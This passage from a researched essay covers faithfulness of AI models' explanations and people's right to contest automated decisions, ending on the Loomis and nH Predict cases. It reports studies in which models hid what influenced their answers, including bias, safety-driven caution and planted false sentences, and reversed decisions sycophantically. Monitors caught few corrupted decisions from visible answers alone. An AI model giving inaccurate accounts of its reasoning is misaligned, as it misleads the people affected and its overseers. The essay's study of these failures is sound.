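Across 30 such questions, faithfulness averaged 0.50 for GPT-3.5, 0.34 for GPT-4o and 0.30 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The uncertainty is too large to rank the three models (Claude's uncertainty range is 0.01 to 0.59), and all of them are now old.

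An unfaithful explanation can hide caution as well as prejudice. Another question described a rich man and a low-income man helping at a bake sale, and asked which was generally incompetent. The models nearly always declined to choose, and the two GPT models explained that the story was ambiguous. But when the researchers removed the references to wealth, both GPT models often picked the man who had asked for help with measurements. The story was still just as ambiguous, so the references to wealth had apparently made the models cautious, perhaps because of safety training. Their explanations didn't mention this.

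### An audit of legal reasoning

Legal explanations usually name a rule as well as facts. In *Cited but Not Consulted*, Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026) tested whether the rule affects a model's verdict. They told seven open-weight models, with 8 to 70 billion parameters, to reason step by step, name the legal authority they relied on and give a verdict. Then they replaced the authority in the question with an unrelated one and left the facts unchanged.

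"Authority" is a loose term here. In cases from the European Court of Human Rights, the authority was the article of the human rights convention that the model had to apply. For US Supreme Court opinions, it was an area of law the case might belong to, and for non-disclosure agreements, it was a clause the contract might contain. In the fourth collection, models had to identify what an earlier US case had held, and the researchers replaced that case's name with "Doe v. Roe". The table gives the range across models for the main swap in each collection.

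| Collection | Swap | Verdict changed, all cases | Verdict changed, correct answers differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rights cases | Private life to torture | 31–59% | 21–53% |
| Supreme Court opinions | Criminal procedure to economic activity | 30–77% | 33–67% |
| Non-disclosure agreements | One clause to another | 43–50% | 50–67% |
| Holdings of earlier cases | Real name to "Doe v. Roe" | 0–22% | – |

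The models named the correct authority in 67 to 100 per cent of their answers. This was easy because the instructions required them to name an authority, and in most of the tests the question had already mentioned the correct one. They typically repeated it in their first sentence.

Only the last column shows clearly whether a model responds to a change of article. If prison staff read a detainee's medical letters without consent, that may violate the right to private life but hardly amounts to torture, so the verdict should change when the article does. But if the facts violate neither article, "no violation" is correct both times, and a model that applies the law perfectly will appear to have ignored the swap. Sadhu and colleagues therefore also ran the test on cases where exactly one of the two articles was violated, so that a model that answered both questions correctly would always change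 its verdict.

None came close, but ordinary mistakes explain part of the shortfall. If a model answers each question correctly with probability *a*, and its errors are independent, its verdict will change in this share of cases:

a² + (1 − a)²

On the contracts, the models were right 58 to 77 per cent of the time. At that accuracy, their answers should have changed in about 51 to 65 per cent of cases, which is close to the observed 50 to 67 per cent. In the human rights cases, by contrast, Qwen3-8B changed its verdict less often than its accuracy would predict. It was right about private life in 89 per cent of the cases it answered. If it was equally accurate on the other article, its verdict should have changed about 80 per cent of the time, but it changed only 48 per cent of the time. It seems to have often formed one view of the facts and given the same answer whichever article the question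 named.

The authority did have some effect. In every model tested, swapping the article changed more verdicts than rewording the human rights question, which changed 14 to 23 per cent. The result for holdings should not count against the models, because the passage around the missing name still described the earlier case, and the correct holding was the same whatever the case was called. Sadhu and colleagues accept that the name may have been redundant.

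They also used each model's internal calculations to estimate the sentence in its written reasoning at which its verdict settled, and checked whether the model mentioned the authority again from that point on. The largest model, Llama-3.3-70B, changed its Supreme Court verdicts more often than any other, in 77 per cent of cases, but mentioned the authority again in only 10 per cent. Qwen3-14B mentioned it again every time but changed its verdict in only 30 per cent. How much a model discusses a rule in its explanation is therefore a poor guide to whether the rule affected its verdict.

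These rates are rough because each comparison used only about thirty cases. The true rate behind a measured 31 per cent could plausibly be anywhere from 14 to 48 per cent. The contract figures in the last column rest on only 10 to 12 cases per model. All the models were far smaller than the leading ones, and neither the 70-billion-parameter model nor one trained for legal reasoning was consistently better. The audit also varied authorities, not personal facts, so it gives reason to distrust "under the regulation, your claim fails" but does not show whether "because your hospital stay ended on 16 March" is any more trustworthy.

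FACET, a 2026 study by Venkateshwar Reddy Jambula, comes closer to that question by changing the facts of US tort cases, which concern harms such as injuries caused by carelessness. According to Sadhu and colleagues, it checked whether the factors a model cited changed with the facts. Moderately canonical factors did, but highly canonical ones, presumably those that every textbook discusses, did not. A model may cite the latter by default, whatever the facts. Illness is the standard excuse for a late benefits form, so it may be the reason that most needs checking.

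### What frontier models leave out

Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) gives reason to doubt that the working many models write out before they answer shows their real reasons. Linzmayer and Elhadad cite it as evidence that the rate at which models mention a hint that influenced them is often below 20 per cent.

More recent models have the same problem in the answers that users see. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) asked eleven frontier models general-knowledge questions along with a user's suggested answer. Each model had to end its response by naming any information it had relied on. The researchers asked each question four more times without the suggestion. They counted the suggestion as influential if the model gave the suggested answer when it saw the suggestion, but at most once in the four runs without it.

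When a suggestion had influenced their decision, nine of the eleven models acknowledged it in only 1 to 31 per cent of cases. GPT-5.5 did so in 55 per cent, but it also credited the suggestion in 23 per cent of cases where it had made no difference. GPT-5 mini credited the suggestion in 71 per cent of cases where it had made a difference and 65 per cent where it had not, so its acknowledgments were almost no help in telling the two apart. GPT-5.5's accuracy averaged 66 per cent across the two kinds of case, which no other model beat, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

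Training can make models' reports of what they relied on more accurate. Zhou and colleagues used the reruns to correct the final line of models' answers, where the models stated what they had relied on, and then trained the models on the corrected answers. For the small model Qwen3-8B, the accuracy of that line rose from 49 to 86 per cent. Training the same model to acknowledge influences in its working brought the accuracy of the working to 74 per cent but left the final line at 50. After training on users' suggestions alone, Qwen3-8B became worse at acknowledging the results of software tools. A model trained to report some influences might therefore still fail to report the effect of a discharge letter.

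Linzmayer and Elhadad found a similar gap between working and answer when they added false sentences to medical questions. Models mentioned the false sentence in their working 81 to 98 per cent of the time, but in their visible answers only 7 to 90 per cent of the time, depending on the model and the sentence. When the sentence just asserted a wrong answer, 87 per cent of GPT-5.4's visible answers left it out, and 61 per cent of those had adopted the wrong answer. A monitoring model told what to look for caught 78 per cent of corrupted decisions when it could read an open model's working. No monitor caught more than 32 per cent from visible answers alone. Frontier model companies withhold the full working, so a benefits office that buys such a model would usually have only the visible answer.

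Even a model's full working can omit something that influenced its answer. In 40 cases, a smaller model had adopted the wrong answer without mentioning the false sentence. Linzmayer and Elhadad removed that sentence from the question and added the beginning of the model's original working. The more of the working they added, the more likely the wrong answer became, so the false sentence had influenced the reasoning.

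Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that tests with planted hints wrongly count explanations as unfaithful when they are only incomplete. A short text can't list everything that affected an answer, and in some models more than half of the explanations that failed such a test passed other tests of faithfulness. This is a fair objection to the research method, but it would not help the tenant much. If she lost the benefit because of bad spelling, a letter that mentions only lateness misleads her, even if what it says about the lateness is accurate.

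### Explanations as predictions

The best evidence in favour of models' explanations comes from a different kind of test. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* treats an explanation as faithful if it helps someone predict what the model will do next. One model might judge whether a patient has heart disease and explain why. Another model then predicts the first one's answer for a real patient who differs in one or two details, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

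gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If predictions were right 70 per cent of the time without the explanation and 79 per cent with it, the gain would be 0.30. Across 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, the gain ranged from 0.11 to 0.37. Models' own explanations also helped more than explanations that other models, even stronger ones, wrote for the same answers. So the explanations contain information about how a model decides, including some that an outsider would miss.

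Explanations can also mislead. In 5 to 15 per cent of cases, all five predicting models got the answer wrong after reading the explanation. In one such case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car run over four men and making it swerve into four women. It let the car continue, and explained that with equal numbers it would avoid taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved, which showed that the pedestrians' gender had decided its choice, despite the reasonable-sounding principle it gave.

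This result is compatible with the failures in the other tests. Explanations that improve predictions on average are useful to an office that wants to know how its model generally behaves, but the explanation for the tenant's one decision may still be misleading.

### Judges' reasons

The reasons people give have the same weakness. None of the federal judges in the war crimes experiment mentioned sympathy, although it seems to have influenced many of them. A judge who does this need not be lying, because people may not know what influenced them. Zhou and colleagues compare their models to people as described by an old theory from social psychology, which says that we partly infer the causes of our own behaviour, much as an observer would.

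Judges' reasons can still expose mistakes. In the car accident case, many judges wrote that the two people lived in different states, which revealed how they had arrived at the unexpected law. A model's explanation can similarly reveal an error, such as a wrong date or a repealed rule. Such an error justifies reviewing the decision, even if the error turns out not to have affected the outcome.

A model's stated reasons may be no more faithful than a judge's, but they are much easier to test. An office can change a fact in a file and run the model again repeatedly, with no memory of earlier runs affecting the result. A judge who has decided a case can't forget it and decide again without one of the facts. Researchers can give different versions of a case to different judges, but this shows what influences judges as a group, not what influenced one judge in one case.

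### Checking the decision itself

*Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) asked models which of several documents would change their decision most if it were removed, then checked their answers by removing each document in turn. The models' reports were unreliable. A claim that the office considered the tenant's circumstances is therefore credible only after someone has rerun her case with those circumstances changed.

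Suppose the office continued her benefit and told her the reason was her hospital stay. It could test this by deleting the discharge letter and every other mention of the stay, then running the file ten times. To allow for noise, it would also need to run the file ten times with only an irrelevant page deleted. If the benefit ended in nine of the ten runs without the stay and in none of the comparison runs, the stay made the difference.

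If the office refused her claim, deleting the hospital stay should produce another refusal whether or not the model had weighed it. The office would have to strengthen the excuse instead, for example by extending the stay to 18 March, the day her form arrived. If the model still refused every time, the sentence "We have taken your hospital stay into account" would be very hard to believe, because it is difficult to imagine a better excuse under the rule. If the model granted the claim, the office would know that the stay could affect the decision, and that the two days between her discharge and the form's arrival had probably decided the case. It could tell her so, and she could explain what happened on those days.

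The office should also change details that must not count, such as her nationality. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) argues that if changing such a detail reliably changes the decision, the person has grounds to challenge it, and that detecting this often takes several different changes to the case.

The reruns are evidence about her decision only if the office uses the same version of the model, the same instructions and the same fixed rules as it did originally, so it must keep a record of them. If the model drafted the refusal and an officer signed it, the reruns would show what influenced the draft, but not whether the officer read the discharge letter.

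## Hearings, appeals and whether models change a decision for the right reasons

Rerunning the tenant's file tests only the details it contains. If the discharge letter never reached the office, she may be the only person who can supply it. Contestability is an affected person's ability to be heard, challenge a decision and get it changed for good reason. Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, argue that this should be an individual right. US proposals for regulating AI mostly focus on checking whole systems in advance, but a system that passes can still wrongly end one tenant's benefit.

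### What each kind of challenge can repair

People can contest a decision in four main ways, which deal with different places where a detail can drop out.

| Mechanism | What it can repair | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Stating one's case before the decision | A detail missing from the file | The model ignores what the person adds |
| Correcting the record | A detail that a summary left out or got wrong | The person never sees the summary |
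| Receiving reasons | An explanation that hides the real grounds | The reasons are not what moved the decision |
| Review by a person or second system | A detail that had no effect, or that a rule wrongly overrode | The reviewer sees only what the first system saw |

Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine*, on government AI, argues that people must be able to present relevant factors that an automated system left out. For the tenant, a box on the form to explain why it is late might be enough. A hearing also tends to make a procedure seem fairer, which is a separate benefit.

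To correct the record, she has to see the text the model is given. If the model decides from a summary, a copy of her original documents won't show her that the summary omitted the operation. The office could send her the summary to check before the model decides, as one AI arbitrator already does.

Reasons help the tenant only if she can argue with them. *Contestable AI by Design* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2022) reviews research on this subject, including work by Clément Henin and Daniel Le Métayer, who think people need a justification as well as an explanation. An explanation describes how a decision came about, for instance that lateness weighed heavily. A justification says why the decision is a good one, for instance that the scheme excuses illness only while the illness prevents contact, and that the tenant was home for two days before her form arrived. She could answer by showing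 that she was too weak to leave her bed. *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making* (Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues, 2026) and *Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) draw similar distinctions.

If the stated justification played no part in the decision, refuting it may not help the tenant, because the model could refuse again and give another reason. The law can prevent this by holding the office to the reasons it gave. Under *SEC v. Chenery*, a Supreme Court case from the 1940s, US federal courts judge a government agency's decision on the grounds the agency relied on, and do not accept better ones that its lawyers think of later.

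A reviewer can give weight to a detail that the model ignored, or make an exception where the law allows one. Alfrink and colleagues describe proposals for automated review, in which a second system outside the organisation would check decisions and pass any disagreement to a person. But two models given the same defective summary would probably agree.

Kaminski and Urban sort rights to contest into four types using two distinctions. A right can set precise rules, such as a reply within 30 days, or a broad standard, such as "a meaningful opportunity" to object. It can govern only the procedure, or it can give people grounds that entitle them to win. A purely procedural right could guarantee a tenant a prompt reply from a senior officer without obliging that officer to accept any excuse.

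### Legal rights in the EU and Britain

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, forbids basing decisions with legal or similarly significant effects solely on automated processing, unless the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, people have at least the right to obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. A benefits office would normally rely on a law that authorises automation, and for such laws the article requires only "suitable measures" to protect people. Dignum, Michael and colleagues point out in *Contesting Black-Box AI Decisions* that the GDPR sets no procedure for contesting a decision.

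Two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice have strengthened these rights. The SCHUFA case, decided in December 2023, concerned a German credit agency that calculated scores for lenders. The court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. By the same reasoning, a model's assessment of the tenant could count as an automated decision even if an officer signed the letter.

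In Dun & Bradstreet Austria, decided in February 2025, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that a complex formula was not enough. It suggested that it might be enough to tell customers how far different data would have changed the result, which is what a paired-case test measures. A plausible explanation that a model writes afterwards should not satisfy the ruling, because the explanation must cover what was actually applied.

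Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also covers decisions that people make using AI. It gives those affected a right to a clear explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision, but no right to have the decision changed. It applies to many of the uses the Act lists as high-risk, including deciding on public benefits and helping judges interpret facts and law. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the starting date, but in May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone the main rules for these systems to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter, but it depends on the high-risk category those rules define, so it is doubtful how much anyone can use it before then.

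Britain has relaxed its version of Article 22. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, lets organisations automate most significant decisions. They must tell people about these decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. A decision counts as automated if it had no "meaningful human involvement". Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, including health data, so they would probably apply to a decision that used the tenant's discharge letter.

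### Statements to simulated jurors

These rights are worth little if the decision-maker never changes a decision, and just as little if it gives way to anyone who insists, because persistence then counts for more than circumstances. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* describes the same tension in human judges, who must be open to persuasion and still reach their own view.

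*When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (Wu, 2026) tested what defendants gain by speaking. GPT-5.4 wrote 500 disputed US criminal cases, each with two alternative defendants, and a statement of about 15 sentences for each defendant. A practising lawyer checked them. Twenty models played 12 jurors with different backgrounds and politics, and gave more than 400,000 verdicts, half of them without seeing the statement. Wu scored the verdicts from 0 for not guilty to 15 for the most serious crimes.

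Depending on the model, 68 to 86 per cent of verdicts stayed the same after a statement. Statements raised the average severity in 15 of the 20 models, by up to 0.59 points for Qwen3. The largest fall was 0.55 points, for Gemini 3 Flash. Claude Opus 4.6 gave a harsher verdict after 13.7 per cent of statements and a milder one after 7.9 per cent.

Judging the same case twice would also change some verdicts, and Wu does not report how many. But chance alone should make verdicts harsher about as often as milder, so it can't explain a result as lopsided as Claude Opus 4.6's. It could explain most of the changes for GPT-5.5, which made 9.0 per cent of its verdicts harsher and 8.8 per cent milder.

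Some of the harsher and milder verdicts were reasonable. In a bribery case, a Claude Haiku 4.5 juror convicted a defendant partly because of his admission, which is evidence. A Gemini 3 Flash juror acquitted a woman accused of concealing a murder weapon after she explained that she wanted to protect her family from retaliation. But other jurors treated regret as a confession. It is impossible to tell from the study how often verdicts changed for good reasons, because the statements mixed facts, legal excuses, remorse and appeals to emotion, and the cases had no agreed answers.

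The most consistent influence was how well the defendant's background suited the juror's politics. The instructions partly encouraged this by telling models that the background of the juror they were playing might affect their decision. A model deciding benefit claims without playing a character might not react the same way.

Wu also asked 12 Americans without legal training to judge 25 of the cases before and after reading the defendant's statement. After reading it, they gave a harsher verdict 16.5 per cent of the time (about 50 verdicts) and a milder one 13.3 per cent of the time (about 40). This difference could easily be due to chance, so it is weak evidence that speaking hurts defendants when people judge them. In these 25 cases, statements raised average severity by 0.29 points for the human participants and by more for 12 of the 20 models, including 0.87 points for Claude Opus 4.6.

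### The advantage of a better advocate

The persuadability study kept the facts the same and changed the quality of the argument. It used 15 appeals on which the real judges had disagreed, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four models acted as advocates and wrote arguments of up to 300 words for both sides. Ten pairs of models or settings then acted as judges, reading one argument for each side, always from different advocates. Since advocates were equally likely to argue either side, each should have won about half its cases if advocacy made no difference. The study measured the departure from half as

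p = |m₁ − m₂| / 2n

where m₁ and m₂ are the two advocates' wins in n cases. The result is 0 if they win equally often and 0.5 if one always wins.

Advocacy influenced every judge. The strongest advocate beat the weakest in 63 to 91 per cent of cases, and in 66 to 79 per cent when the judge was Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro or GPT-5.1. Before such a judge, a tenant with a skilled adviser would have a large advantage over one who wrote her own letter.

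That advantage would be legitimate if better advocates made better legal points, and to some extent they did. Advocates given a summary of the arguments from the real case beat the same model without the summary in all eight pairings, though usually by a small margin. But the judges also reacted to things that have little to do with the law. The Qwen3 models favoured advocates who made more arguments, while Gemini 3 Pro favoured those who made fewer. The judges found GPT-4o the least persuasive advocate, but neither of two law graduates who compared the arguments ranked it last. The graduates' rankings are a weak standard too, since they agreed with each other on only 100 of 180 pairs.

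Reversing the order of the two sides changed the result in 11 to 58 per cent of cases, though some of these changes are noise. Without any arguments, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave its less common answer in 8 to 11 per cent of runs, so two identical runs would disagree at least that often. The 11 per cent of its results that changed when the order was reversed are therefore weak evidence that order mattered. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave its less common answer in only 3 to 5 per cent of runs, so two identical runs would disagree at most about 10 per cent of the time. Reversing the order changed 16 to 18 per cent of its results, so order probably did affect it.

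One part of the study closely resembles an appeal. Each judge first decided a case without arguments, then read an argument by GPT-5.1 for the side that had lost. In one version, the judge saw only the case and the argument. In the other, the argument came as a reply in the same conversation, below the judge's own decision. The table shows how often the decision changed. (Each range covers two reasoning settings.)

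| Judge | Earlier decision hidden | Earlier decision shown |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11–18% | 55–66% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29–44% | 75–88% |
| GPT-5.1 | 17–19% | 6–11% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7–11% | 10–11% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 74–76% | 46–59% |

The judges read the same arguments in both versions, so the merits can't explain the differences. The study attributes the Claude models' behaviour to sycophancy, meaning that models trained to be helpful tend to agree with the user. GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek tended to stand by their first decisions. An office using one of these models could therefore raise or lower the success rate of appeals by choosing whether to show the model its first decision.

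A judge that seems hard to persuade may just be bad at comparing arguments. GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning was among the least persuadable judges when given arguments from both sides, but it changed its decision about four times in five when given only one side's argument. Its choices between two arguments were apparently partly random.

### Deference to false authority

People who appeal often cite the law, and sometimes they get it wrong. In *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026) tested whether models notice these errors. They wrote 1,127 multiple-choice questions about how one piece of EU legislation affects another, for example by repealing it. Models answered them with no documents, with the real legislation, and with versions that had misleading changes to details such as dates or scope. The instructions allowed models to disregard documents that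 seemed misleading. The researchers ran the same comparison on medical exam questions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Model and subject | No documents | Sound documents | Altered documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, law | 70.5 | 97.5 | 14.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, medicine | 86.9 | 89.7 | 18.8 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, law | 62.6 | 92.5 | 13.4 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, medicine | 84.1 | 86.4 | 54.8 |
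| Llama 3.1 8B, law | 46.7 | 68.0 | 31.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, medicine | 62.6 | 63.7 | 11.9 |

With altered legislation, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored below the 25 per cent expected from guessing, so it was following the documents. Molfetta and colleagues conclude that models defer to false authority more in law than in medicine, but their figures support this only for the two GPT-OSS models. Gemini did almost as badly in medicine as in law, and the other four models did worse in medicine.

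Following a statute is also usually right. Laws change, and a model that relied on its memory over the current text would make other mistakes. Llama 3.1 8B resisted the altered legislation best, but it was the least accurate with the real legislation. A human officer who received a convincing forgery of the regulations might believe it too. The office should give the model the law from its own verified source and check any legal text in an appeal before relying on it.

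### A test with three arms

None of these studies shows whether a model changes its decision when it should and otherwise holds firm. To test this, the office could start with refusals that experts agree were right on the original file. Suppose the tenant's form is four days late and her only excuse is that she had a slight cold. The testers then send three kinds of appeal:

1. A new material fact. The tenant adds the letter showing that she was in hospital. The decision should change.
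2. The same facts, argued better. A welfare adviser rewrites her account of the cold persuasively, adding no fact and no valid legal point. The decision should stay the same.
3. Pressure without content. She insists that the office is wrong, says how disappointed she is and threatens to complain. The decision should stay the same.

The testers also need a neutral appeal that only asks the office to look again, as a measure of noise. If R is the share of refusals that the model reverses, a simple score is

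selectivity = R(new fact) − R(pressure)

A model that never reverses its decision scores 0, and so does one that always does. A model that reverses 90 per cent of refusals after a new fact and 5 per cent under pressure scores 0.85 (0.90 − 0.05). The testers should report the second arm separately, as R(better argument) − R(neutral appeal), which shows how much a good adviser improves an appellant's chances when the facts don't justify a different result.

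Refusals that were wrong from the start need a separate test. If the model ignored a discharge letter that was already in the file, an appeal that points to the letter should succeed. Pressure might also get the refusal reversed, but a model that gives in to pressure would also give in to people with no valid excuse.

The three studies suggest some refinements. The testers should run each appeal both with the first decision shown and with it hidden. They should include invented regulations as another kind of pressure, and new but irrelevant facts, such as the hospital stay in January. Some appeals should contain a damaging admission, for instance that the tenant was well enough to go shopping on 13 March. The model should take that admission into account, but it shouldn't treat an apology for the delay as an admission that she had no excuse.

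### When human review helps

If a model fails this test, a human reviewer can act as a safeguard, but Alfrink and colleagues warn that having someone at the end of the process does little unless that person can overturn the decision and has more information than the machine supplied. They add that reviewers can make decisions worse, so organisations should compare results with and without them.

Human review worked in a study of a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff saw a computer's risk score when deciding whether to investigate a call, and a technical fault made some of the scores wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, although they did not know about the fault. Besides the score, they could use the caller's account and other records.

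In an experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing a rating that supposedly came from AI. The most experienced group gave the correct rating 82 per cent of the time when the supposed AI rating was right and 46 per cent when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80 and 20 per cent. Having the whole image in front of them was not enough to prevent these errors. Seeing the supposed AI rating first probably influenced how they read the image.

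Most of the bail judges who overrode an algorithm did worse than it did, but an appeal can give a reviewer a new fact that is as easy to check as the broken leg in Meehl's example, which those judges often lacked. Review should work best when the officer reads the whole file and the appeal before seeing the model's decision, and has the time and authority to reverse it. The office can check whether its officers are really reviewing decisions by including some files with decisions it knows are wrong and counting how many they catch.

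Even a good reviewer can help only people who appeal. A tenant recovering from an operation may be too ill to do so, or may assume that the office has already considered her letter. Alfrink and colleagues collect several proposals for making appeals easier, such as letting other people appeal on someone's behalf, letting claimants talk directly to the decision-maker, and publishing appeals so that people can compare their treatment with others'. Officers could also review a random sample of refusals in full, without waiting for complaints.

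## Systems in use and the rules that demand individual consideration

Courts and insurers used software to assess people long before language models could read a file. When those people went to court, they struggled to establish what the software had not taken into account, or even whether it had made any decision.

### A risk score at sentencing

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors believed he had also been the driver in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. The sentencing judge received a report with scores from COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending from a defendant's criminal file and an interview. It rated Loomis high risk on all three of its scales. The judge ruled out probation, citing these ratings, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record under supervision. The sentences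 totalled eleven years, six of them in prison.

Loomis appealed, and in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered three objections. The company behind COMPAS kept its method secret, so he could not check its accuracy. The scores used gender. And the judge had relied on data about groups, although Wisconsin entitles defendants to an individualised sentence.

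The court accepted that COMPAS identifies high-risk groups, not particular high-risk people. According to the state's corrections department, someone young and unemployed, with an early first arrest and a history of failure under supervision, will get a medium or high score for violence even if he has never been violent. The department expected its staff to disagree with the scores in about 10 per cent of cases because of circumstances the program does not pick up, like the broken leg in Meehl's example, and it wanted them to override the score in those cases.

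Even so, the court upheld the sentence. It held that judges may consider a score but may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. The score also can't be the deciding factor in whether an offender can live safely under supervision. Judges must give reasons for the sentence that are independent of the score, and reports containing scores must carry written warnings about the program's limits.

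The case did not establish that the judge had overlooked anything about Loomis. His lawyer accepted that the defense would not have challenged the same sentence if nobody had mentioned COMPAS. Loomis could also check 21 of the program's questions and answers, such as how often police had arrested him, but he could not check how much each answer counted.

The trial judge later stated that the sentence would have been the same without the score, and the Wisconsin Supreme Court concluded that the score had carried little or no weight. Nobody could test either claim, because a judge, unlike a model, can't decide the same case again without knowing the score. Requiring judges to give reasons independent of the score makes a sentence easier to review, but a judge swayed by a score can usually find other reasons for the same result.

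### Predicted days of care

The best-known dispute in medicine concerns nH Predict, a tool made by naviHealth, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, explains that the tool compares a patient with about six million others in a database and predicts how many days of care the patient will need. UnitedHealth used it for people in Medicare Advantage, the privately run form of Medicare, the US public health insurance for older and disabled people.

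Gene Lokken, who was 91, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. According to a 2023 lawsuit by his estate and other families, UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, then stopped because of an algorithm. His family paid for nearly a year of care until he died. The families allege that the company let the algorithm replace doctors' judgment about what patients needed.

UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed in September, admits that Lokken was hospitalized, that his records show the fractures, that he had physical therapy in early July 2022, that someone appealed on his behalf, and that his plan did not cover his care after the denial. It denies most of the rest. ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit* reports the company's position that nH Predict only supports care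 and that qualified physicians decide what is medically necessary.

In February 2025 a judge dismissed several of the families' claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. The surviving claims, for breach of contract and of the accompanying duty of good faith, depend on whether UnitedHealth kept a promise in its policy documents that clinical staff and physicians would make decisions. That question differs somewhat from whether the tool neglects individual circumstances, because a physician could decide every claim personally and still give each patient the typical number of days.

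On 9 March 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota issued the most informative ruling so far in *The Estate of Gene B. Lokken, et al. v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* (2026). UnitedHealth must give the families documents on how nH Predict works, whether its designers meant it to replace physicians, how much money the company expected to save, and how it paid and disciplined the staff who recommended care. It does not have to give them the tool's data, rules or source code, or the medical guidelines behind it. The court did not decide whether the tool makes coverage decisions.

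In its *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota gave the families until 31 December 2026 to ask to represent other patients as a class, and expected the case to be ready for trial in about December 2027. On 1 September the court extended one deadline and asked both sides to propose new dates for others, so the timetable may have slipped. Georgetown Law's list of major filings, which runs to 18 September, includes no ruling on the class or on who is right.

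Two pieces of evidence favour the families. A US Senate investigation, which the March order cites, found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict. Potter, a former insurance executive who now criticises the industry, says internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1 per cent of the predicted days, and that staff risked discipline if they missed it.

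The target is the more informative of the two because it suggests how a prediction could become a decision while people remained formally in charge. Its effect depended on how the company applied it. If each stay had to be within 1 per cent of the prediction, staff had almost no room to respond to a patient's circumstances. If the limit applied only to the average, they could give one patient ten extra days as long as others left early.

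### Why reversals on appeal prove little

Many news stories and posts report a "90 per cent error rate" for nH Predict. As Potter explains, this figure comes from the complaint, which alleges that about 90 per cent of appealed denials were reversed, but that only about 0.2 per cent of patients appealed. Out of 100,000 denials, that would be 200 appeals and 180 reversals. The reversal rate doesn't measure how many of the other 99,800 denials were wrong.

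Suppose that a is the share of denials that people appeal and r is the share of those appeals that succeed. Even if every appeal reaches the right answer, the share of all denials that were wrong could be anywhere in this range:

a × r ≤ share wrong ≤ a × r + (1 − a)

| | Denials appealed | Appeals that succeeded | Possible share of all denials that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| nH Predict, as alleged | 0.2% | 90% | 0.2% to almost 100% |
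| All Medicare Advantage plans, 2023 | 12% | 80% | 10% to 98% |

The range for the share of denials that were wrong across Medicare Advantage is still very wide, but even its lower end, 10 per cent, is troubling. Insurers in the programme denied 3.2 million requests in 2023, so that rate would mean about 300,000 wrong denials.

Patients with strong cases, helpful doctors or determined relatives are probably more likely to appeal, which would make the reversal rate higher than the true error rate. But some with the strongest cases may be too ill to appeal. A reversal also doesn't show what went wrong. The insurer may have ignored a doctor's note, or the note may have arrived only with the appeal.

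A reversal rate also can't show that the tool is at fault unless it is compared with the rate for decisions made without the tool. Appeals succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time across all Medicare Advantage plans, including for many services that don't involve nH Predict. The alleged 90 per cent reversal rate may therefore reflect how insurers treat appeals in general. Independent doctors could find the actual error rates with and without the tool by reviewing a random sample of both kinds of denials that nobody appealed.

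### Laws against deciding by averages

People fear being treated as an average case, and several rules now prohibit it. The most important applies to Medicare Advantage and was adopted by the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare. In the same regulation, CMS (2023) defends insurers' power to require approval before treatment as a way to contain costs and spare patients unnecessary care. Since 2024, insurers have had to base decisions about medical necessity on the patient's medical history, the physician's recommendations and the clinical notes. McDermott Will & Emery's *CMS Releases Guidance on Coverage Criteria, Use of AI and More* notes that CMS contrasted this with relying on software that does not consider individual circumstances.

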